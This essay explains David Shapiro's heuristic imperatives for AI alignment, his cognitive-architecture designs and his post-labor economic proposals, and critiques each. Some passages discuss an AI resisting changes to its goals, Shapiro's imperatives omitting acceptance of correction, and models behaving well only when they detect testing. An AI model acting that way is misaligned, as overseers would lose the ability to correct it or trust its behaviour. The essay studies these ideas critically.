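# David Shapiro's heuristic imperatives and post-labor economics

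## Who David Shapiro is and how his work moved from AI alignment to economics

David Shapiro is an American writer and YouTuber who used to be an automation engineer. Until 2023 he wrote mainly about the goals he thought a machine should have if it can outthink the people who built it. Since then he has turned to economics, with proposals for how people could get an income, and keep some political power, if machines do most of the work. He calls this "post-labor economics", and since December 2025 he has been trying to build a movement around it, Labor Zero. He publishes mainly on YouTube and in a Substack newsletter. He is not the Penn State economist of the same name.

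### The two problems

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue goals that its makers, or people generally, would endorse. It is rarely a concern with ordinary software, because someone can switch off a program that misbehaves. Shapiro worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has many definitions but usually means AI that can match people across most intellectual work. In his 2022 book *Benevolent by Design*, he anticipated machines that would soon equal human intelligence and exceed it shortly afterwards.

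He posted the opening pages of that book on OpenAI's developer forum, under the heading *[BOOK] Benevolent By Design is NOW AVAILABLE*. In them he argued that such a machine will probably arrive because nations are racing to build it, and that a mind much smarter than its keepers will eventually get around any restraint. Restraints therefore can't keep people safe in the long run, so the machine has to want to behave well and to correct itself indefinitely. He compared it to a dog that needs no leash. He thought humanity would get only one attempt, and that he already had the solution in three goals, which he later named the heuristic imperatives: reduce suffering, increase prosperity and increase understanding.

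Shapiro's economics starts from the fact that most people of working age depend heavily on wages, or pay for work. Households can also receive transfers and capital income. Transfers are payments from a government, such as pensions, welfare or a basic income. Capital income comes from owning things, and includes dividends, interest and rent. A retired nurse who draws a state pension, holds some shares and still works two shifts a week has all three kinds of income.

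In *Post-Labor Economics Explained in 8 Minutes*, Shapiro worries about a cycle in which firms pay workers to make things, workers spend their wages on what firms make, and owners take a profit. If firms no longer need the workers, the wages stop, and much of aggregate demand (total spending on goods and services) disappears. Firms then lose customers and governments lose tax revenue, so the owners suffer as well.

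Shapiro also makes a political argument. He holds that the threat of strikes has long forced the powerful to make concessions. People whose labor nobody needs can no longer make that threat, even if a government sends them a cheque every month. He treats the loss of wages and the loss of leverage as one event, which is why he writes so much about ownership, voting and surveillance in his economic work.

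### From automation to alignment

Shapiro spent two decades in technology, much of it in cloud automation, as he told the London Futurist podcast in *Post-labour economics, with David Shapiro* (2025). Cloud automation uses software to set up and run servers that technicians used to manage by hand. Two ideas from that job recur in his later work. He recalls that few people believed in cloud virtualisation (running many simulated computers on shared hardware) in 2007 and that it had become standard about ten years later, and he expects AI to follow a similar course. He also holds that technical limits are never the final obstacle to automating something, because it still needs approval, from a manager for an office system or from voters for a driverless car.

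Shapiro turned to AI with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. In an interview with the American podcaster Jim Rutt, available as the unrevised Jim Rutt Show *Transcript of EP 317*, he said he saw at once that this was where technology was going and wanted to work on its safety. He began fine-tuning GPT-2 and then its successor, GPT-3. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on chosen examples to give its output a particular character. It takes far less money and computing power than building a model from scratch, so an engineer working alone could do it.

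From there he moved to what he called cognitive architectures, which combine language models, memory and control steps into one system that can act. The industry now sells much the same idea as "agents". He started his YouTube channel to show this work. At the beginning of 2023 he left his corporate job because it had come to seem pointless to him, according to Video Highlight's *I'm quitting AI*, a summary of one of his videos. His main works and campaigns are listed below.

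| Date | Work | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | *Natural Language Cognitive Architecture* | Book on building a thinking system out of language models |
| 2022 | *Benevolent by Design* | Book on goals that an AGI would keep of its own accord |
| 2023 | GATO framework | Community plan for spreading those goals through models, companies and governments |
| 2023 | ACE framework | Layered software design with moral principles at the top and task execution at the bottom |
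| November 2023 | "Post AGI Economics" | YouTube video, one of his first public treatments of the economic question |
| 19–28 July 2025 | "Post-Labor Economics", parts 1 to 6 | Substack series, a trial run for a book |
| 30 December 2025 | "I'm starting a movement" | Substack post launching Labor Zero |
| 17 March – 16 April 2026 | Labor/Zero | Kickstarter campaign for the book |
| 22 June 2026 | Labor Zero Charter | Twelve objectives and twelve values |
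| 27 September 2026 | *Labor Zero* | Announcement that the book is on pre-order |

Shapiro had written about the end of work before his apparent change of subject in late 2023. In the opening of *Benevolent by Design*, he predicted "the death of work as we know it", with machines permanently replacing human intellectual labor, and hoped this might free people from the daily grind. In 2022 he gave the point one paragraph before turning to the danger of a badly built AGI. Three years later he had made it the subject of a series that, by Rutt's count, came to about 250 pages.

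Shapiro's audience did much to move him from AI alignment to economics. He told Rutt that anyone who talks about AI in public soon gets asked what it will do to the listener's job and family, and that some people ask in anger. He recalled in *Understanding Post-Labor Economics in Six Easy Steps* that the November 2023 video grew out of a talk he gave at Clemson University in South Carolina and the questions students asked him there. It became the most popular video he had made. By July 2025 he was advising people not to watch it, because he had since read and argued so much about economics that he considered it badly out of date. The 2025 series and his later work are therefore a better basis for judging his economics, although the 2023 video is the version most of his viewers have seen.

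### Why he left alignment

Shapiro has explained his departure more than once, and the explanations do not quite match.

He gave Rutt a milder account. He had started out believing that AI would inevitably kill everyone unless enough clever people worked to prevent it, a belief he now considers naive. Within a couple of years the field had become crowded, in his opinion with people who had no training or experience in AI. Universities, governments and the companies building the most advanced models had also begun to take the problem seriously. He concluded that he had nothing more to contribute, and spent about a year working out what to do instead before settling on economics.

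Shapiro may remember his younger self as gloomier than he was. He opened *Benevolent by Design* by warning that a nation that gets the machine wrong could end humanity, but he also wrote that one that gets it right could bring an age of plenty. He called himself an optimist in the same pages.

Shapiro gave a harsher version in April 2025, after forecasters including Daniel Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a superintelligent AI takes over within a few years. In his reply, *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence*, he wrote that he had once taken the risk of extinction seriously enough to run his own alignment experiments, and had found it "not difficult to give AI any values I wanted". He then took his doubts to other people in AI safety. Many of them wanted a pause in AI development, as an open letter had demanded in March 2023, and he told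 them that rivalry between states made a pause impossible. He says that they ganged up on him for this, and that when he pressed them for data they had only thought experiments and a few artificial laboratory tests. He now calls his own alignment book "totally irrelevant".

Shapiro is rude about his targets in the essay, but he also criticizes himself. He argues that prominent pessimists mistook their fame for proof that they were right, and says he felt the same temptation. He too became better known by warning that AI might kill everyone, and he found the attention intoxicating.

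These are different reasons for leaving. He told Rutt, in effect, that the problem was now in capable hands. In the essay he argued that it had never been shown to be hard, and that many of the people working on it were deluded. The claim in the essay matters more, because it bears on whether anyone needs his three imperatives. If a developer can give a model any values, bad ones as easily as good ones, then the choice of values becomes more important. He also doesn't say in the essay which models he used in his experiments, what he tested, or how he judged that the values had taken hold. Fine-tuning a model to write approvingly about human welfare is a much weaker result than showing that a far more capable system would keep those values while acting on its own, and his book was about systems of that kind.

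He kept writing about the subject, but he no longer believed that alignment was an emergency or that he personally had to help solve it. Personal Learnings' *David Shapiro*, an index of his newsletter, dates "The Case for Accelerationism", his argument for speeding up AI research, to 19 August 2024, and an essay comparing the development of AI to the domestication of animals to February 2026. In August 2026 he released a video titled "AI Escapes Containment (But it doesn't matter)".

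### His audience and the Labor Zero movement

Public figures suggest that Shapiro has a modest but loyal following. In mid-2026 the newsletter directory Reletter, in its entry for *David Shapiro's Substack*, listed hundreds of paid subscribers and 306 issues. He certainly has more free readers, and the likes on his posts give some idea of how many people are paying attention. In early August 2025, his list of posts on the site showed between 9 and 44 likes for each of the six instalments of the 2025 series. Two later posts got more, with his *Post-Labor Economics* page showing 175 likes for the announcement of the movement and 388 for a 1 May 2026 essay on how AI will change society. A reminder in April that the crowdfunding campaign had 48 hours left got 9.

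That campaign is the best measure of commitment, since it asked people for money. Shapiro ran it on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter with a goal of $8,000. BackerKit (2026), using Kickstarter's data, recorded $23,529 from 568 backers at the very start. With fifteen days left, the total was $38,172 from 989 backers, according to PledgeBox's *Labor/Zero* page. The campaign had therefore raised almost five times its goal by the halfway point, a success for a long book on economics by an author outside the universities. But well over half of the money and the backers had arrived at the outset. That pattern fits giving by existing followers, since pledges would more likely have sped up if the idea were spreading to strangers. The average pledge was about $39, closer to the price of a book than to what an organisation asks of a committed member.

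Shapiro wants Labor Zero's readers to form a movement. He previously ran a community called New Era Pathfinders, which he advertised as a place to learn AI skills and people skills, according to channel text reproduced in Video Highlight's *David Shapiro*. Labor Zero is more political and aims to end the need to work for a living. In *My movement is taking shape* (June 2026), Shapiro described it as a growing coalition of thinkers, builders and ordinary people. He called them "labor abolitionists" and used "laborists" for people who believe that work is necessary for survival and dignity.

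He also gave them the charter. He wrote that he had studied past movements and decided that this one needed a short common text as well as a long book. He calls such a text a Schelling point, a game theory term for something people can converge on without first agreeing to do so. The charter's objectives range from spreading capital ownership to banning automated coercion by the state, and its last value commits the movement to lawful and non-violent methods: ballot initiatives, shareholder pressure, boycotts, strikes, and citizens' assemblies. That caution is consistent with what he told Rutt. He complained about people in Silicon Valley who imagine burning society down and starting again, and said that attempts to rebuild a whole society at once have generally killed millions of people.

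Labor Zero is a social movement at a very early stage. It has a founder, a charter, about a thousand people who have paid toward a book, and an audience that argues with Shapiro in the comments. The charter has no list of member organisations and no membership figure, and Shapiro names no party, union, legislature or public body in it that has adopted the programme. The governments he mentions, such as Norway, Alaska and Singapore, set up their public funds for their own reasons, long before he began to write. He more or less concedes how early the movement is when he calls the charter one tiny step and says that the greatest idea means nothing until people spread it and act on it.

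In January 2025 Shapiro was writing the book with Julia McCoy, his co-host at the time, under the title *The Great Decoupling*. By June 2026 he had a finished manuscript, now called *Labor Zero*. In his latest update, *Post-labor Economics explained in 10 minutes* (27 September 2026), he announced that Amazon was taking pre-orders. For now, the free series of July 2025 is still the fullest statement of his economics.

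## The three heuristic imperatives and whether they could align an AI

Shapiro's three goals for an autonomous AI are to reduce suffering, increase prosperity and increase understanding, all "in the universe". Without that phrase, the goals total six words, which explains the subtitle of *Benevolent by Design*, "Six words to safeguard humanity". He designed software around the goals and founded a community to spread them.

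### Why goals rather than controls

Shapiro wants moral goals for machines that can outthink the people guarding them, not for every machine. In *[BOOK] Benevolent By Design is NOW AVAILABLE*, he writes that a hammer can stay a hammer, and that nobody wants to argue with a microwave about the ethics of oatmeal. Any restraint on a machine that can outthink its guards is a puzzle set by people, and the machine is by assumption better at puzzles than they are. The guards also have to stop every escape attempt, because a single failure lets the machine out.

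That is why Shapiro relies on principles that an AGI would "deliberately and intentionally choose to adhere to". There is some reason to think it would keep them. An AI whose goal is to reduce suffering can work out that it would reduce less suffering if someone changed its goal, so it has a motive to prevent the change. Shapiro's plan relies on this effect to preserve good goals, but AI safety researchers usually treat it as a danger because an AI with a bad goal would protect that too.

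This is a good argument for caring about an AI's goals, but a weaker one for relying on them alone, since a restraint that will fail in ten years is still useful until then. It also doesn't explain how to get a machine to hold a particular goal, and his critics have pressed hardest on that.

### How the three goals should check one another

In 2021 Shapiro called the goals core objective functions. In machine learning, an objective function is the measure that a system is trained to improve. His example was Commander Data, the android in *Star Trek* whose aim is to become more human. The later name, heuristic imperatives, is a more exact description of what he wants. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that usually works and gets better with practice, and an imperative is a duty, so a heuristic imperative is a duty that the machine always has but must learn to carry out.

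Shapiro includes reducing suffering because every living thing reacts to harm, as a person reacts to touching a hot stove. The GATO Framework's *Heuristic Imperatives*, written by his community, spells out all three goals. Reducing suffering covers pain, distress and inequality among all sentient beings. Prosperity means well-being and flourishing as well as economic growth, for all forms of life. Understanding covers knowledge, wisdom and better decisions, in AI systems as well as in people. The AI has to pursue all three goals at once and balance them, as people balance their own needs.

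If a powerful AI's only goal were to reduce suffering, the surest way to eliminate it would be to end all life, painlessly if possible. Adding the goals of increasing prosperity and understanding would rule this out, because nothing can flourish or learn on a dead planet. An AI that pursued only understanding might run cruel experiments, and one that pursued only prosperity might work people or animals to exhaustion, but the goal of reducing suffering would count against both.

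*Conceptual Framework for Autonomous Cognitive Entities* (Shapiro, Li and colleagues, 2023) avoids the verbs "minimize" and "maximize" in the imperatives to leave room for trade-offs. A machine that must minimize suffering has a reason to continue until none is left, while one that must reduce it has at least partly followed its instruction once there is less than before. The community's explanation partly undoes this choice by including an instruction for AI systems to "minimize harm".

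Shapiro wants an AGI to keep its principles forever but also to revise its understanding of them as it learns, and he doesn't resolve the tension between these aims. The wording of the imperatives can stay the same while their meaning changes. For example, a machine that gradually came to count its own growth as prosperity would have acquired a new goal without breaking any rule.

### Getting the goals into a machine

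The easiest method is a system prompt, which is text that a developer puts before every conversation. *Use these three heuristic imperatives to solve alignment*, a post by a supporter of Shapiro on the AI safety forum LessWrong, reproduces the prompt, which describes the chatbot as autonomous and lists the three imperatives. The developer enters it before any other goal. This takes almost no effort, but the prompt is only text, and a user can add more text that contradicts it.

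Shapiro had already tried fine-tuning. He published his training data under the name daveshap in *Core Objective Functions*, where he called the goals "the solution to the Control Problem". The model he lists there, a version of OpenAI's Curie, dates from October 2021. Each request to it pairs a situation with one of the goals. In his example, someone is confused about how to apply to college, and the request ends with "Reduce suffering". The model describes the suffering, guesses at its causes (perhaps nobody else in the family has been to college) and suggests remedies, such as asking a teacher for help. The answer is sensible, but the model considers only one goal at a time, so this training doesn't teach it what to do when the goals conflict, even though the point of having three is that they check one another.

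Shapiro's most ambitious method was reinforcement learning with heuristic imperatives, or RLHI. Developers at the time relied heavily on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Shapiro objected that people often want things they don't need. In a 2023 video, he argued that training should serve "what all life needs". *Shapiro's GATO, a rare attempt at community action to Align AI* (2023) quotes the video at length.

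Under RLHI, two AI judges replace the human raters. One decides whether an answer fits the imperatives, and the other picks the better of two answers. Their verdicts become training data for new models, which can then judge more answers. The judges are the weak point, because if they approve answers that only sound kind, each round of training repeats the mistake.

A related danger is mesa-optimization, in which a model learns an easier goal that happened to score well in training and then pursues it elsewhere. Shapiro recognised this risk and proposed using many specialised models, so that no single one could mislead the whole system. That helps when the models make different errors, but models that learned from the same text and the same judges could well make the same ones.

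### Two designs for a thinking machine

Shapiro never expected a language model to do all this alone. GPT-3 kept no memory between requests and could handle only a few paragraphs at a time. He proposed the Natural Language Cognitive Architecture to address these limits. Posting as daveshapautomator (2021) in *Coming Soon*, he announced that the book about it was out on 5 August 2021. He asked readers to picture a philosopher locked in a library who communicates with the world only by letter and keeps a private diary.

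The design has two loops that share a database. The outer loop takes in a plain-text description of the situation (the context), adds relevant memories, moral judgments and plans (the corpus), and writes a response (the output). The inner loop has no contact with the world. It goes over material in the database and files its conclusions in dossiers, which the outer loop can look up when it next responds.

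Shapiro built a chatbot this way, though he admitted that some parts didn't work well yet. He liked the design partly because all the thinking is in readable English, so he thought the AI couldn't hide its intentions. That claim is too strong, because a language model can write down a respectable reason for an answer it reached in some other way.

*Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, also argued that alignment researchers should take designs of this kind seriously. It argued that programs such as AutoGPT, which wrap a language model in a script that lets it act, were just the beginning.

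In 2023 Shapiro and three co-authors at Clemson University described a different design, the Autonomous Cognitive Entity (ACE) framework. It has six stacked layers, with orders passed down and reports passed up. One of their examples is Jeeves, an imaginary household robot.

| Layer | Its job | In an untidy house |
|---|---|---|
| Aspirational | Holds the moral principles and the mission | Serve the family, within the three imperatives and human rights |
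| Global strategy | Fits the mission to the surroundings | Clutter is building up and the family dislikes it, so tidy the house |
| Agent model | Tracks what the machine can and can't do | Jeeves can wash dishes but can't repair wiring |
| Executive function | Writes the plan, with tests for success | Which areas come first, and how tidy they should be |
| Cognitive control | Picks the next task | Clean the living room now |
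| Task prosecution | Acts | Pick things up and wipe the surfaces |

When Jeeves finishes the living room, the bottom layer compares the result with the plan's definition of success and sends a signal up to cognitive control, which picks another task. After a failure, cognitive control can try again or switch tasks. It also tracks the ratio of successes to failures, which Shapiro and colleagues call frustration, and too many failures signal that it should change its approach. News of a moral dilemma should go all the way to the top layer. They compare this to a person leaving dinner to rescue a kitten from a predator. If the family asks for something that violates the imperatives, Jeeves politely refuses and explains why.

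The top layer has authority over everything below it, but its decisions depend largely on what the other layers pass up, and they pass up only what seems significant. A lower layer that fails to recognise a moral problem won't report it. The authors also write that an ACE machine has no "base instincts" that could hijack it, as fear can hijack a person. But they expect to build it from language models trained on human writing, and any habits the models picked up from that writing will be present in every layer.

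Shapiro and his co-authors prefer to keep the principles in a readable text that many models can consult. They warn that training principles into a model can cause mesa-optimization. This warning is in tension with RLHI, a plan from the same year to train the principles into a model.

Nobody had tested the design as a whole, and the paper states that the full model "has not been implemented yet". It mentions experiments on the wording of principles but reports no data from them. Jeeves and the other example, a video game character called Bob who wants a large, loving family, are stories about how the layers would behave. The paper proposes later tests using standard AI benchmarks, simulated attacks, mathematical proofs of safety properties and user surveys.

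### The GATO community

Shapiro launched the seven-layer Global Alignment Taxonomy Omnibus, or GATO framework, in 2023 (it is unrelated to DeepMind's Gato model). He offered a programme that anyone could join at whatever level suited them, instead of calling for a pause in AI development.

The GATO Framework starts with model alignment, which means publishing free datasets so that developers can easily adopt RLHI. The second layer is autonomous systems, where engineers build the imperatives into whole architectures. In the third, decentralized networks, aligned AIs would use blockchain technology to reach agreement and jointly exclude or shut down misaligned ones. In the next two layers, companies adopt the framework to lower their risks and improve their reputations, and governments back it with laws and tax breaks. An international treaty would then set up a research body like CERN, the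 European physics laboratory, with members paying according to their GDP. In the last layer, volunteers would build global consensus through schools, the media and local campaigns.

The blogger who wrote up the launch had worked on policy at every level from local to international, and called the proposals the best set they had come across. But they found the proposals weaker with each layer, and pointed to the failures of successive UN conferences. The networks in the blockchain layer would also need a way to tell an aligned AI from one that only acts aligned, and anyone who could do that would already have solved much of the alignment problem.

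GATO's followers produced documents and some small software projects. *Heuristic Imperatives Assessment Framework*, by jormeijer, proposes a way to score an AI's answers to moral scenarios. Whoever writes a scenario gives each criterion a weight, such as 0.9 for recognising harm and 0.7 for judging the effect on prosperity, and explains the choice. The summary lists future work but gives no scores for any actual model. *gato-toolkit* generates scenarios, from minor personal problems to global disasters, and prompts a language model to choose which of several actions best fits the imperatives. Its developers label it unstable and experimental. Because the model evaluates its own work, a good result would show only that it can recognise a good answer.

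On their home page, *AI Coordination Strategy*, the GATO Framework's organisers claim thousands of members and hundreds of contributors to the website. The site was still online in June 2026, but the organisers name no company or government that has adopted the framework, their page on the imperatives is still marked as a work in progress, and Shapiro has moved on to economics. GATO looks dormant, although a few volunteers may still be working on it.

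### Objections and replies

The goals are vague, and they can conflict. For example, testing a new drug on animals causes suffering now but may bring understanding and prosperity later. All three imperatives apply, but none of them settles whether to run the test. Shapiro and his supporters can reply that human morality works this way too, since people use judgment to weigh several principles, none of which always takes priority. That is a fair reply for a household robot whose owner can switch it off, but it's less reassuring for a machine that nobody can control, because that machine's judgment is final. With numerical weights like jormeijer's, whoever picks the numbers still has to decide how to resolve the conflicts.

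A commenter on the LessWrong post raised a different objection: "AI is prosperous and all-knowing. No people, hence zero suffering." The protection against ending all life wouldn't prevent this outcome, because the machine would remain to prosper and understand. A defender could answer that prosperity means the flourishing of all life forms, which rules out killing most of them. But that definition comes from the community's explanation, and the prompt contains only the goals. The explanation also counts machines among the life forms that should benefit.

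The ACE framework does better here, since it adds the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which explicitly protects people. But it ranks the imperatives above human rights, so the imperatives prevail if the two conflict. The stated reason is that putting human needs ahead of nature's sets people against the natural world they depend on.

Other LessWrong readers granted that Shapiro knew the standard problems but thought he imagined only how things could go right. One pointed out that understanding ethics isn't the same as caring about it. A fraudster may know the same things about fraud as a fraud investigator. Under the original post, a commenter pasted the text into GPT-4 and found that it could explain the problems well when asked for problems rather than reassurance. A model's ability to argue either side on request doesn't show how it will act.

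The fairest comment in that thread called the imperatives "thoroughly insufficient" but a reasonable starting point for the AI of the time. The commenter worried that even a perfect description of human values might fail on adversarial examples, which are unusual inputs that make a model misbehave even though it does well on ordinary ones. Another commenter contrasted security-minded alignment with adjusting small models until their output "looks" correct. Shapiro doesn't answer this concern in his own work. His test case of a college applicant is very unlike an attack, and the ACE paper leaves simulated attacks for later.

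Shapiro's second defence is that many aligned AIs would keep the bad ones in check. A reader who works on AI governance doubted that there would be many AIs of equal strength, because the best systems cost so much to train. This reader preferred a few developers under international supervision. Another reader feared that humanity would be collateral damage in a war between good and bad AIs, even if the good ones were on its side.

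### Do written principles govern behavior?

Whether the heuristic imperatives could align an AI depends largely on whether a model acts on principles that its developers write in plain language. Shapiro was early in trying to guide models with such principles. AI companies have since made this a normal part of training, though there is no sign that they got the idea from him.

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published a method called Constitutional AI in December 2022. A model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles. An AI judge then uses the principles to compare pairs of answers, and its preferences guide further training, much as in RLHI. The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 is far longer than Shapiro's three imperatives, includes reasons for its guidance, and puts support for human oversight ahead of the model's other values.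 OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by who gives them, with the company's own rules above those of developers and users.

Shapiro's imperatives are not ranked, and none of them requires the machine to accept correction. That fits his belief that control will fail. The AI companies are less confident of getting the values right the first time, so they want to be able to fix them.

Training of this kind changes behavior. In Anthropic's original experiments, human raters found the resulting models less harmful than models trained on human feedback alone. But the raters were judging replies in conversation. Acting by itself is a harder test for a model, because it may have a task to finish, tools to use and nobody monitoring it.

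The gap between understanding and caring that the LessWrong reader described would matter most here. A model might correctly explain why an action is harmful and still take it if that were the quickest way to finish the job. Asking the model about ethics wouldn't reveal this gap. Watching it act would be better evidence, but a model that could tell it was being tested might behave well for that reason alone. That would be the worst explanation of good behavior for Shapiro, since he needs a machine that behaves well even when nobody can force it to.

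## Post-labor economics: replacing wages with ownership

In his economic work, Shapiro mostly assumes that machines will do what their owners want, and he worries that they will do it so well that owners stop hiring people. He chose the name "post-labor" because he thought the alternatives were too optimistic. In *What do I mean when I say "Post-Labor Economics" anyways?*, an undated essay, he rejects "post-scarcity" because land in Malibu, for example, will still be limited. Robots may build houses around the clock, but lumber will still be heavy and slow to grow. He does think, however, that human labor will no longer limit how much an economy can produce.

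### From cheap machines to missing customers

Shapiro argues that once a machine is better, faster, cheaper and safer than a person at some job, it makes no sense for a firm to pay the person. He sorts what people offer employers into strength, dexterity, cognition and empathy, and thinks machines will eventually surpass people in all four. Competition can drive this change even if owners aren't unusually greedy. In *The Pyramids of Prosperity and Power, Visualized* (2025), he imagines Company A automating and halving its prices, which ruins Company B. Company C then starts up with no employees and ruins Company A.

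When every firm does this, spending falls along with wages. Lower prices don't solve the problem, because firms that respond to weak sales by automating further and cutting prices again eliminate still more wages. Shapiro calls this the Economic Agency Paradox.

That leaves households with transfers and capital income. In *Post-Labor Economics Lecture 03* (2025), Shapiro suggests that wages could fall from 60–80% of aggregate demand to 20–50%. Transfers and capital income would eventually have to cover the difference. This is hard to dispute, since households can borrow or spend their savings for only so long.

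Shapiro's claim that everyone loses if nothing covers it is weaker. Firms also sell to governments, rich people and one another, so an economy could go on building data centers and yachts while most people got poorer. This matters because he relies on the owners' self-interest. *Post-Labor Economics Update* (2025) argues that companies will agree to spread ownership because they can't sell cars to a nation of bankrupt people. But a carmaker that gives away shares bears the whole cost, while the recipients will spend most of the money on other companies' products, so each firm would prefer that others give away shares instead. Shapiro half-concedes this in the lecture when he says that BlackRock, the giant asset manager, won't simply give its property away, so his plan needs laws and tax incentives.

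### Why new products might not bring new jobs

Economists usually answer predictions of mass unemployment by pointing to new kinds of work. Machines wiped out most weaving jobs, but people now work as cloud engineers, a job nobody in 1850 could have imagined. Shapiro accepts this history but argues that new jobs appeared because technology made things cheaper, people spent the savings on new things, and only human workers could make them. He calls the belief that new things must always require human workers the "anthropocentric fallacy". Using his own house as an example, he says no law of physics or economics requires that people build it. He does think employment may rise temporarily while firms hire people to install the AI and robots.

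Shapiro is right that no law guarantees new human jobs, but people may still have work even if machines are better at everything. If robots and computer chips are scarce, their owners will put them to the most valuable uses and may leave other work to people. Economists call this comparative advantage. It doesn't guarantee a decent wage, though. Shapiro told The Jim Rutt Show that a humanoid robot's labor might cost one to three dollars an hour over its life. People could still find work at that rate but wouldn't earn enough to live on.

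Shapiro expects two kinds of paid work to last. One is work where customers want a human, which he places on the "authenticity axis". People want to watch human athletes and singers, and some will want a human barista. The other is work where the law requires a person who can be held responsible, which he places on the "statutory axis". His examples include judges, other public servants, and a president whom people can fire or jail.

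The statutory category is fairly new. In 2025 Shapiro told Rutt that liability was no reason to keep a human in a job, because anyone harmed by a machine can sue its owner. By February 2026 he was listing owners among the people the law would still need. The two positions are consistent, but owning a robot isn't a job, so the example does little to show that paid work will survive. Judges are a better example, though a country needs relatively few of them.

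He has also warned that the remaining jobs could be bad. With so many people competing for them, employers would have more bargaining power, so he wants higher minimum wages and guaranteed benefits for those who still work. He dismisses guaranteed government jobs, arguing that unemployed developers don't want to dig ditches, and he doubts that firms will shorten the workweek to spread the remaining work among more people.

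### Why he doesn't want people to live on a basic income

A large universal basic income (UBI) would make up for missing wages, but they aren't the only problem. Shapiro wants a UBI, but he doesn't want it to make up most of anyone's income. In *Who Owns the Automated Future?*, a July 2026 interview, he says it should probably be permanent, because people need time to build up capital. He also suggests separate payments from the city or county, the state and the federal government.

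His main reason is that workers lose leverage along with their wages. In his November 2025 newsletter, Shapiro attributes the power of a strike to four features of labor. It is inseparable from the worker, it can't be stored, workers can refuse to provide it, and firms and states can't do without it. AI removes the last feature, so refusing to work achieves nothing. Someone who lives on a government payment is in the reverse position, because the government can threaten to stop paying.

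He relies heavily on history for this argument. He told Rutt that the plague made labor scarce in medieval Europe and gave workers there some bargaining power, while rulers in tsarist Russia and imperial China had plenty of peasants and placed little value on their lives. These examples, chosen to fit the argument, show that scarce labor can help people win rights, but not that people lose their rights once labor stops being scarce. Retired voters have no labor to withhold, yet politicians are often afraid to cut their pensions.

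Shapiro also has practical objections to relying on a UBI. In the lecture, he describes people who lose their Social Security because a clerical error records them as dead, and who then spend years getting back on the program. He adds that a UBI would distort local markets. If everyone in Detroit received $2,400 a month regardless of what the city produced, much of the money might leave without creating anything there, whereas people with property would look for good investments. The objection about local markets is weak, because a dividend from a national fund would arrive in Detroit just as a UBI would, and recipients could spend it in the same places.

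Ownership is supposed to solve the political problem. Shapiro says in the interview that a person who owns a data center controls its power switch. If every household had voting shares in robotics companies, power grids and chipmakers, citizens would get the returns and a say in how the companies behaved. But a household with a few shares in a thousand companies couldn't shut any of them down. It could only vote along with millions of others, roughly as it can in an election. Its ownership also depends on courts and governments recognising it, so a government willing to cut off a UBI might also confiscate dividends. Ownership is probably somewhat safer than a welfare payment, because rich and powerful people would have their own reasons to defend property rights, but it doesn't replace the ability to stop production.

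### How households would get capital

Most households can't afford to buy into this economy, so Shapiro proposes several other ways for them to join it. His priority is a national public wealth fund. In the version he described in July 2026, a company could give the fund about 1% of its shares each year in place of some of its tax, up to a cap of 5 to 10%. A company worth $100 billion would give $1 billion in shares in the first year and reach the 10% cap after ten years. If a state such as California ran the scheme, a company that moved away would lose its tax break, but the public would keep the shares it had already received.

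The fund could spend its returns on public services or pay them to households. Payments would rise and fall with the fund's surplus, and in a bad year there might be none. This would protect the fund but make the payments an unreliable replacement for wages. The government would also give up tax revenue now in return for dividends later, while still having to pay for schools and hospitals.

Shapiro's biggest fear is that politicians will raid the fund, so he wants the constitution to protect it. He cites Alaska, which puts oil money into its Permanent Fund and pays residents a yearly dividend. Alaska's constitution protects the money in the fund but not the dividend, and in 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the dividend money. National protection would be stronger if it covered the payments too, but amending the US Constitution takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters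 of the states. Shapiro says in the interview that a constitution could protect a UBI in the same way. If so, a protected UBI would be about as hard to end as a protected dividend, and his main reason to prefer the dividend would be the votes that come with the shares.

Those votes wouldn't count for much under his own cap, because a fund with 10% of a company can influence its managers but the other shareholders can outvote it. Shapiro also says the state should cast some of the fund's votes on the people's behalf, which gives the leverage to the government rather than to citizens who might need protection from it. Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (2026) describes an OpenAI plan for a public fund, started with donated shares, and a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders that would make companies transfer 50% of their equity, with voting shares and board seats. Like Shapiro,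 the Washington think tank CEPR would have companies hand over shares instead of paying corporate income tax, but those shares would carry no votes. Of these proposals, only the Sanders bill would give the public anything close to control, and it would do so by concentrating ownership in the state, which Shapiro says he opposes.

Shapiro also favors baby bonds, which are accounts that a government opens for children and that grow until they are adults. The federal government's Trump Accounts are similar, with a single payment of $1,000 for eligible children born from 2025 through 2028. Shapiro considers this inadequate. At 7% a year, it would grow to about $3,400 by the age of 18. He also likes Britain's employee ownership trusts, which hold a company's shares for its workers and give retiring owners a tax advantage for selling to them. He wants workers to be able to take part of their pay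 in stock, so that someone who helps automate their own job keeps a share of the gains.

Employee ownership would work best early on, while companies still have employees. If Shapiro is right that firms will eventually have almost none, a trust set up later would benefit very few people. It would also do nothing for people who never found a job, which is why he needs the wealth fund and the baby bonds too.

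The May 2025 newsletter lists 16 mechanisms of this kind, including rebates from cooperatives and royalties on personal data. In Shapiro's example, an 18-year-old receives a UBI of $1,200 a month and $3,000 a year in property income. If they live on the UBI and reinvest the $3,000 each year at 7% above inflation, they will have about $75,000 after 15 years and $190,000 after 25. The larger sum would yield about $13,300 a year on top of the $14,400 UBI, enough for a frugal life in some places. Shapiro also writes that someone who started at 18 could live comfortably without working by 33, but on these figures that would require much lower prices or much larger dividends.

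Taxes have to change as well. Shapiro estimates that individual income and payroll taxes bring in roughly four-fifths of federal revenue, and both would shrink along with wages. He would tax data centers, robots, energy and chip production instead. Data centers suit this purpose because a company can't move one after building it, though it can choose a state with lower taxes beforehand. He would also put part of the proceeds from public resources, such as radio spectrum, into the fund. He counts some money twice, because a tax on AI companies reduces the profits that are supposed to pay the fund's dividends.

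### From blockchain to voting shares

Shapiro has changed his mind about ownership. In *Post-AGI Economics II* (2024), he favored collective over private ownership of assets such as farms, data centers and power plants. His slogan was to seize the means of production and put it on a blockchain, a digital record that is shared across many computers and hard to alter. By May 2025 he was calling private property "the primary anchor" of his program and criticizing socialism for abolishing it. The later plan still includes cooperatives and public funds, but markets set prices and individuals keep their investments.

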